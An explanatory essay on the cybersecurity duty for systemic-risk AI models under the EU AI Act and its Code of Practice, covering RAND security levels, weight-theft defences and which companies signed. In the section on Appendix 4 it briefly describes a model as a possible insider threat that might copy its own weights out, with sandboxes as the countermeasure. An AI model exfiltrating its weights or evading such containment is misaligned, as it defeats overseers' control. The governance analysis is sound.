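# Cybersecurity duties for systemic-risk AI models under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, and how industry responded

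## What does EU law require, and of whom?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. Most of them concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The Act calls the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market "providers". Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, including keeping the model secure. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them.

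The security duty takes up a single line of the Act. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, and its Safety and Security chapter sets out one way for providers to meet the duty.

### What a provider has to protect

The most valuable thing to steal is the set of files containing a model's weights ("parameters" in the Code), the very large collection of numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Many providers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests over the internet. Most safeguards depend on that arrangement, because it lets the provider filter requests, keep logs, close the account of someone who misuses the model and fix a weakness once it is discovered. If a thief runs a copy on other machines, the provider can do none of this and has no way of getting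 the copy back. Training also builds some refusals into the weights themselves, and a stolen copy keeps these, but further training can remove them.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places four duties on providers of systemic-risk models, the Act's term for the most capable group. They must test the model, including by attacking it themselves, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses. They must also report serious incidents and, under Article 55(1)(d), "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model". Article 55 places the cybersecurity duty on the provider alone, so a provider that rents its servers from a cloud company is still responsible for it.

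The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, help clarify this duty. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no obligations of their own. The European Commission's text of *Recital 115* lists the dangers a provider should consider: accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. An employee can leak a model by mistake or release it on purpose, with no outside attacker involved, and a user can get around a safety measure with a cleverly worded request, without access to the weights. So the duty seems to cover more than theft, the usual focus of discussion.

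The same recital lists what to secure (weights, algorithms, servers and data sets) and some ways to do it: operational security, specific cybersecurity policies, established technical solutions, and controls on digital and physical access. Protection should cover the model's entire lifecycle "if appropriate". The European Commission's text of *Recital 114* adds that the duty applies whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a product.

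The Act does not define "adequate". The closest it comes is the closing phrase of recital 115, under which measures should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". The Act specifies neither an attacker that the protection must withstand nor a technical test that it must pass. A provider could argue that adequate security keeps out ordinary criminals, while a regulator could argue that a model with dangerous enough capabilities must withstand a foreign intelligence service, and Article 55 does not settle the question. The vagueness is useful because a flexible standard can rise as models become more dangerous, without new legislation, but it leaves providers guessing at what the regulator will accept. Much of the Code's practical importance comes from this uncertainty. Its signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop.

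### Which companies the duty binds

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, a model that once counted as having high-impact capabilities may stop doing so as other models improve.

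Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would take about twelve days to reach that total. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts.

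The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will. Providers often know in advance. *Recital 112*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, explains that training a large model takes a lot of planning and that providers allocate the compute beforehand, so a company can know well before training ends that its model will reach the threshold. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, it may designate the model anyway.

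A provider can contest the systemic-risk label when it notifies the Commission. It must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, those arguments should rest on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the label stays. A provider whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

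The commonly cited figure of about 5 to 15 covered providers is a working assumption. It comes from the opening statement of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, written by the independent experts who led the drafting. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. An earlier Commission Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), similarly attributed the systemic-risk models of the time to "a handful of companies".

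The drafters doubted that the number would stay so low. They pointed to estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them presumably well behind the frontier. That would not mean hundreds of providers, since one company can train many models. The drafters wanted the Commission to update the threshold, set up a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and consider criteria other than compute. Article 51 already obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but a year later, the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. For late 2026, 5 to 15 is therefore a fair estimate of the number of companies near the frontier, but probably too low for the number above the threshold. A firm with a large but unremarkable model owes the same security duty as the leaders until it persuades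 the Commission otherwise, although it can argue that less protection is "adequate" for its model.

### What the Code can do for a provider

The Code is based on the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, which tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models and covers matters such as documentation and copyright. A code was due by 2 May 2025, but the final version came out about ten weeks late, on 10 July. The Commission announced in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that 13 independent experts had written it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns Article 55.

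Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" with the four duties until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a recognised European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard, such as a company that declines to sign the Code, must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

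Following the Code gives a provider less legal protection than complying with a harmonised standard. A provider that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that authorities must then prove that the provider does not comply. The Code creates no such presumption. By its own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, warned clients that it therefore offers no legal certainty. In principle, a signatory could follow every security measure in the Code and still be found to have inadequate protection.

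On 1 August 2025, the Commission reduced that risk, without removing it, by publishing an opinion that the Code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the assessment extends to the cybersecurity measures under Article 55(1)(d). The AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, reached the same view. Outside experts wrote the Code, but the Commission, which would bring any case, has now endorsed its method. It would therefore be awkward for the Commission to fault a signatory for choosing that method, though it could still find that the signatory had carried it out badly.

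The original Article 56(6) allowed a stronger form of approval, in which the Commission could adopt an implementing act, a binding legal measure, to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, deleted that power. Its recital 41 explains that formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. Now the Commission alone assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. In guidance on a different code, about labelling AI-generated content, the Commission says the new single assessment has the same legal effects as the old procedure.

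Article 55(2), which the Omnibus did not change, still refers to providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice", although the procedure for approving one no longer exists. Recital 41 is evidently meant to resolve this inconsistency, since it provides that companies should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. But it cites Article 54(2), which concerns providers' authorised representatives, when it presumably should cite 55(2). The intention is clear enough that the error should do signatories little harm.

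As of late 2026, there is no harmonised standard for Article 55, and none looks close. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for the AI Act. In October 2025 they took exceptional measures to have them available by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). One of them, on quality management, was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. These standards are for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring and policing. They include a cybersecurity standard, but it covers those systems rather than the security of model weights. The Commission has delayed the launch of standards for general-purpose models so that it can test the Code first, MLex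 reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach*. The Code was meant to fill in until a standard arrived, which may take years.

### When the duty applies, and what the Omnibus changed

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it, with fines or by other means, until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it received information from providers and pressed them to improve their practices.

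Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The three models that the drafters named as examples were already on the market in July 2025, so the later deadline applies to them but not to successors released since then. The extra time therefore matters little for the most advanced current models, though the weights of older models are still worth stealing.

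The Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers began, did not postpone these duties. It leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, including the threshold, the notification procedure and the wording on cybersecurity. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of the rules on high-risk AI systems as the Omnibus's most consequential change. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes to the Act, none of which moves a date for general-purpose models.

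That guide wrongly presents the AI Office's new powers, in Articles 75a to 75d, as powers over the providers of general-purpose models. Article 75a concerns the supervision of AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model. The Commission already had exclusive authority over the models themselves under Article 88 of the original Act.

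## What security does the Code ask for, and is it enough?

The Code sets a minimum, above which each signatory decides which attackers its "adequate" protection has to stop. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) puts the security rules in Commitment 6 and the concrete measures in Appendix 4. The commitment aims to keep the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft acceptable, and each signatory writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

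### From the Security Goal to the report

Under Measure 6.1, a signatory first writes a Security Goal that describes the attackers its security is meant to withstand. The goal must cover "non-state external threats", insider threats and "other expected threat actors", and account for what the company's models can do now and will probably be able to do later.

The Code's glossary defines the non-state outsider as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. Signatories must therefore defend against more than hobbyists. The Code covers foreign intelligence services only as "other expected threat actors", so whether a company must defend against them depends largely on whether it can plausibly claim not to expect them.

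Measure 6.2 then requires security measures that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. Each entry pairs an objective with a method. For example, one objective is to account for every stored copy of the weights, and the method is a secure internal registry of devices and locations. A signatory may use a different method if that suits its organisation better, but it must still achieve the objective. It may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable, so a half-trained model could have lighter protection than the finished one. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a signatory that has done everything in the appendix must do more if its goal requires more.

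The signatory must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report sets out the Security Goal, the security measures, how they meet the goal and the reasons for any substitutions. It must also describe how far the measures align with relevant standards or guidance. The Code gives one example of such guidance, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND.

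The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. In most cases, signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its own weights, the signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning of the involvement. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories can leave out details that would help an attacker.

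### What the measures in Appendix 4 do

The general security measures guard against stolen passwords, phishing emails, infected USB sticks and software with known flaws, which are common ways into any company's network. With multi-factor authentication, a stolen password is not enough to log in. Under "zero trust", the network keeps checking users and devices after they are inside. Email filters catch suspicious links and attachments, rules on removable media limit infections, and regular updates fix known flaws. These measures are not specific to AI, but an attacker who wants the weights will probably try these routes first.

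A second group of measures protects the weights from someone who has already got in. Besides the registry, the company needs alerts when anyone copies weights to a device it doesn't manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit and keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip, so a stolen disk is useless without them. The company has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which exposes them, so the Code allows decryption only for legitimate use and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

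Signatories also use confidential computing "as appropriate", in which the processor handles data inside a sealed area that other software on the machine can't read. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Restricted entry to data centres and regular inspections make it harder for intruders to steal the weights or plant a device.

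The software that answers customers' requests needs constant access to the weights, so Appendix 4 has a separate group of measures for interfaces, the programs and connections through which people or software can reach the weights. The company approves only the people and programs that need access, checks the list at least every six months, and reviews the interface code for flaws. It also limits how many people can reach the weights through less protected routes, and it can cap how fast data leaves.

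The cap works because weights are large. For example, if a model's weights occupy 1 terabyte (a million megabytes) and the server's only outgoing link is capped at 10 megabytes per second, copying them out takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. That gives monitoring staff time to notice and cut the connection. Over an uncapped link of 1,250 megabytes per second, the same theft takes about 13 minutes. The 10-megabyte cap hardly affects ordinary text traffic, since 10 megabytes holds well over a million English words.

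A rate limit only helps if someone monitors the traffic, and it doesn't stop an employee from leaving with a hard drive. A thief could also send 1 megabyte per second for twelve days and hope to blend in with normal traffic. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about rate limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

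The Code treats the model itself as a possible insider threat. Its definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks. Under the Code, signatories run background checks on people and train them to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. To stop a model from copying its own weights elsewhere, they use sandboxes, which isolate the code it runs from the rest of the network. They also check training data for signs of tampering, since someone who can alter the data may be able to sabotage the model without touching the weights.

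The last group of measures, security assurance, checks whether the others work. Signatories hire or assign people to attack their systems (red-teaming), pay outsiders who report flaws, and periodically test the integrity of staff. They install detection tools on all networks and devices, and a security team responds to the alerts. The Code requires independent external reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which leaves the company to judge its own expertise.

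### Which models are exempt

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable weights. A criminal has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download, and the theft would add little to the risk society already faces.

The rule gives sensible answers for two imaginary closed models. Model A was trained with enough compute to count as a systemic-risk model, but a downloadable model beats it at everything, including biology and hacking. A thief would gain nothing new from Model A, so it is exempt. Model B finds software vulnerabilities that no open-weight model can find. It is covered because a stolen copy, with its safeguards removed, would give criminals an ability they could not get elsewhere.

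The Code is less clear about a model that is worse than an open-weight rival overall but better at, say, designing pathogens, because it doesn't explain how to compare capabilities. It does require signatories to interpret the commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On that reading, the comparison should focus on dangerous capabilities, and this model would be covered. A company that looked only at average benchmark scores could conclude that it isn't.

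The reasoning for the exemption also fits theft better than sabotage. If an attacker secretly altered Model A's weights, every customer using it could be harmed, even though a better open-weight model exists. Article 55(1)(d) has no such exemption, so Model A's provider would be unwise to treat the Code's as permission to neglect security.

For a covered model, the security duty under the Code lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Nevo and colleagues point out that securing particular copies has no value once anyone can download the model. Before publication, the developer of an open-weight model must guard it like any other, because testing may show that it is too dangerous to release, and a leak would prevent the company from withholding it. A company that publishes the weights must still follow the rest of the chapter, which requires it to find the systemic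 risks acceptable before it puts the model on the market.

### How the drafts used RAND's security levels

RAND's scale matches five levels of security to five sizes of attack. The table's figures are the upper ends of the ranges Nevo and colleagues give.

| Level | Attack it should stop | People, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
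| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have fewer resources but more access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The Code's first draft, published on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), did not specify a security level. The drafters asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply.

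The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, would have required signatories to protect model weights against well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". It encouraged but did not require SL4 or higher for companies that expected states to attack them. The drafters said they expected feedback on the level.

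Respondents objected that the security measures were too prescriptive, so Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, turned the detailed measures into examples and required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The draft was stricter than the previous one on state attackers, however, requiring signatories that could reasonably foresee attacks at the SL4 level to implement matching security. CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the draft to 11 March 2025.

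The final text of July 2025 has no numbered security level, but it keeps the SL3 attacker. The glossary's description of ten professionals with EUR 1 million matches RAND's almost word for word, with euros in place of dollars. Every Security Goal must also include insiders, whom RAND puts at the same level.

The drafters dropped the express duty to reach SL4 against state attackers. They also weakened the rule on outside reviews. The second draft called for frequent reviews by an accredited third party, while the third called for regular independent reviews where necessary to mitigate systemic risks.

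The assets covered also changed between drafts. The third draft covered "associated assets" such as algorithmic insights, training data and training code, whereas the specific protections in Appendix 4 are for weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that such insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of them on. This makes them hard to write rules for, but a rival who learns them may be able to build a dangerous model without stealing one. The Code's general network security gives these insights some protection.

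The appendix doesn't match any single level on RAND's scale. It includes confidential computing and staff integrity testing, which are SL4 measures, but omits some SL3 measures, including two independent layers of security and controls on suppliers. A company could implement everything in the appendix and still fall short of SL3, in which case it would have to do more to meet its Security Goal.

### Is the Code too weak?

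The Code's minimum doesn't cover attacks by states, which are the most dangerous attackers. Nevo and colleagues identify 38 ways to steal model weights, about a dozen of which are probably feasible only for states. They estimate that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year. Security that stops ten criminals with a million euros may not stop these operations.

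A company at the frontier would struggle to argue that it expects no state to be interested in its models. If it expects such interest, Measure 6.1 requires it to name states in its Security Goal, and Measure 6.2 requires it to have security that meets the goal. So the Code arguably requires the leading companies to defend against states. But "expected" is a looser test than the third draft's "reasonably foresee", because it may depend on what the company believes. The Code also no longer sets a benchmark for the resulting security, so two companies could both name foreign intelligence services in their goals and build very different defences.

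RAND discusses this problem for cybersecurity frameworks in general, many of which now let organisations set their own requirements. That is reasonable when a company would bear most of the losses itself, but it works less well when the company's security matters to society, because companies can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what they need. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) finds the chapter as a whole far more demanding than industry practice, but notes that providers decide how much risk is acceptable and publish little about it. However, they must set their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them when a release is due.

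But there are good arguments for flexibility. The duty also binds companies whose models are well behind the frontier, and SL4 is expensive. It requires four independent layers of security and specialised hardware, and it makes a company less productive. RAND's experts disagreed about whether all this is necessary. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. With so little agreement, a fixed list could have forced companies to spend money on the wrong measures.

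Letting companies substitute their own security methods is easier to defend than letting them choose their own security goal. A company that replaces a listed method must achieve the same objective and explain to the AI Office how its alternative does so. The Code also encourages alternatives that are more efficient and at least as secure. A company's explanation may make a weak substitute look convincing, so the AI Office needs enough technical expertise to recognize one.

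As another safeguard, the Code's recitals state that a signatory's measures will often have to match or exceed the state of the art to count as appropriate. The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a company can't defend poor security by showing that its competitors are no better. This should raise standards over time, but "often" allows exceptions, and the principle doesn't specify which attackers the security must stop.

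Some security specialists want much more than SL3 for frontier models. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach SL5, citing both sophisticated state hackers and weaker attackers who will increasingly have AI to help them. The second threat is a problem for the Code because it defines its minimum attacker by headcount and budget, and ten people with good AI tools may soon be able to do what used to take many more.

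The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to set out what that level would involve. It contains 43 controls and is meant to provide security against nation states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with facilities, hardware and workforce, which companies have to plan years ahead.

Actual practice appears to be some way behind. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues found that frontier companies had not fully implemented several urgent measures, including insider threat programmes and keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, although she expected companies to move them into data centres. She also noted that the laboratories' security levels are not public, so outsiders can't easily check how much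 has improved.

RAND had concluded in 2024 that no company could achieve SL5 and that some of the necessary technology did not yet exist, so it would have been unreasonable for the Code to demand it in 2025. The criticism that the Code is too weak is more persuasive for SL4. The third draft would have required SL4 of companies facing state attackers, but the final text leaves this requirement open to interpretation.

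Its argument about preparation is also persuasive. The Code lets companies add security as their models become more capable, but a model can improve within months, while a secure data centre takes years to plan and build. Signatories must estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier and describe the security they would need then. This should give the AI Office some warning of a security gap, but the Code sets no date by which a company must start building.

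The Code's first review would be a good time to bring back the express duty to withstand state attackers, at least for companies at the frontier. In their statement on the European Commission's final text, the drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

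## Who signed the Code, and why did Meta refuse?

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the whole Code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories on 9 September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed any part of the Code, and neither had the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu.

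The Commission's list doesn't show which signatories have systemic-risk models. The drafters named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as providers of such models in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Canadian developer Cohere among the twelve companies with published safety policies, so these four have at least planned for severe risks. Smaller signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no model near the threshold, so they have no duties under this chapter for now.

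The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how well the Code covers the frontier. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the number had fallen to 22, including xAI, but the large companies have stayed.

The missing Chinese signatures matter less for model theft than for the chapter's other commitments, such as assessing a model's risks before release. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, and under the Code the duty to guard weights ends at publication. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) recorded no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

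### Why the others signed

Mistral was the first leading developer to agree to sign, and OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, the day after the Code came out, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral agreed even though it was one of the European companies that had just asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, as The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports.

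OpenAI agreed to sign on the condition that the AI Board approved the text. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it said the Code was in line with safety work it already did, asked the EU to keep compliance simple for start-ups, and noted that EU countries are among its top markets. Much of the announcement is about data centres, schools and investment, so good relations with European governments were probably one reason to sign. A year later, in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI still supported the Code and called for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules.

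Anthropic said it was signing because the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability. It expected the Code's mandatory frameworks to build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It also asked for the rules to stay flexible, citing its recent update to which attackers one of its security standards covers.

Google had more reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final text was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first version, but feared that the Act and the Code would slow AI development in Europe. It worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

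Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Aleph Alpha, a German signatory, said the Code helps create legal certainty.

None of these companies criticised the security measures. Google's concern about trade secrets comes closest, because the Model Report a company sends to the AI Office describes its defences. Developers have their own reasons to protect model weights, which are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors, so security is probably one of the easier parts of the Code for them to accept.

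### What Meta said, and what others inferred

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He complained that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*). According to The Decoder, he also thought the Code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies.

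Kaplan didn't say which measures he meant, and his statement doesn't mention the security measures. GuruFocus, an investment website, linked his complaint to the Code's requirements for transparency reports, detailed documentation and copyright guarantees. That is plausible, since Google also had concerns about copyright, but it is the website's interpretation.

The cybersecurity duties were probably not Meta's main objection. Meta's best-known models in 2025, the Llama series, were open-weight, so the Code would have required Meta to guard their weights only until it published them. But Meta could have signed the Safety and Security chapter alone, as xAI did, and it chose not to. It may have objected to something else in the chapter, such as the detailed reports to the AI Office, or to the Code as a whole, but the public evidence doesn't settle which.

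Meta was still missing from the Commission's list in September 2026. However, De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, reported on 1 August that Meta had accepted the separate EU code on the transparency of AI-generated content.

Meta has changed how it releases its models. It has published the weights of a smaller model with 30 billion parameters but not those of its flagship, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work, but it did not say whether it would publish the weights. Secret weights are worth stealing, so Meta's refusal to sign matters more for security now than it did in 2025.

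Article 53 exempts free and open models from some of its documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk. Constantin writes that, because of this exemption, Meta's obligations under the Act depend on its decision about the weights. But if Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta claims, it is almost certainly a systemic-risk model, and Meta must meet the documentation and security requirements whether or not it releases the weights.

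### Is the Code too strict?

Kaplan's complaints were part of a wider campaign. Earlier in July 2025, about 45 industry groups had asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to delay the Act for two years, GuruFocus reports. They feared that strict rules would drive talent and capital out of Europe. The Commission declined, although the Digital Omnibus later postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems.

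The European Commission argued that signatories would have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that proved compliance in other ways. In the opening statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters admitted to "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". Their praise for their own work doesn't settle whether the chapter goes further than the AI Act requires.

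Kaplan's charge of legal uncertainty is weak on security, because a company that refuses to sign faces the same vague legal standard with less guidance on how to meet it. He could correctly reply that following the Code doesn't guarantee compliance, and that the Commission could use a signatory's written Security Goal against it.

It is harder to judge whether the security measures go beyond the Act. Recital 115 already mentions weights, operational security and physical access, so encryption, access controls and guarded data centres are clearly within its scope. The Act doesn't mention background checks or a five-day deadline for reporting a breach, but these are details of how to meet a general duty, and a code needs such details to be useful.

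The Code is also voluntary, so in theory its extra measures bind only the companies that accept them. The critics' best response is that the Commission may come to judge all companies by the Code, because it is the only detailed method the Commission has endorsed. A company that wanted a lighter approach would then have to explain every departure from the Code. Whether the Code is optional in practice depends on how willing the AI Office is to accept alternatives.

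The argument about cost is strongest for a company like Mistral. Keeping out ten professional hackers who have a million euros to spend takes a small developer about as much work as it takes Google, but uses a far larger share of its budget. Few European companies are in that position, though. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duty under Article 55, so fears about Europe's start-ups in general mostly apply to other parts of the Act.

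### What refusing the Code changes in law

Article 55 still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the Code. Meta has to show by other means that it complies with every duty the Code covers, including security. The European Commission notes that xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright.

It could do this by adopting most of Appendix 4 without signing the Code, or by building its case on RAND's report or another recognised framework. Either way, it would have to explain which attackers its security should stop, what measures it has taken and why they are enough. The AI Office would then have to assess documents that don't follow the Code's format.

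For that reason, a company that hasn't signed should probably expect closer scrutiny, even though the Act holds it to the same standard as signatories. The Commission can request information from both. Meta also has less say in how the Code develops, because the signatories' taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, works on applying it consistently.

### What signatories say they defend against

Companies were already describing many of the Code's measures before it was final. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report hosted by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compared the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The researchers searched safety frameworks, model cards and similar documents for passages relevant to each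 measure. For most measures in the draft's safety and security section, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

This counts against the view that the Code is unrealistically strict. But the figure covers all sixteen commitments in that section together, so it doesn't show that five companies had each of the security measures. A relevant passage may also describe something weaker than the draft required, and Stelling and colleagues stress that their report doesn't indicate legal compliance. Their result is compatible with CSET's finding that the chapter is far more demanding than industry practice, because five companies can mention a measure even if no company follows every measure.

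Signatories differ in how clearly their public documents specify which attackers they want to stop. Google's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale and recommends security roughly in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, according to the Future of Life Institute. The framework doesn't fix the measures for each level because Google expects them to change substantially, but an outsider can still look up what kind of attack each level should stop.

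Anthropic's main security standard, ASL-3, is meant to protect model weights from non-state attackers, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic narrowed this standard in May 2025, in the update it cited when it announced it would sign the Code. Before then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The update excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. The Code requires every Security Goal to cover insider threats and doesn't exempt sophisticated ones, so ASL-3 might not be enough by itself.

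In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could greatly help expert teams create new biological weapons or dramatically accelerate AI research, but says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic did promise ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and reported in April 2026 that it had launched them.

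A law that binds every company could solve part of this problem, and Anthropic would like third parties to oversee all frontier developers. But the Code lets each signatory decide whether it expects attacks by states, so it doesn't ensure that Anthropic's competitors will match its spending on SL4.

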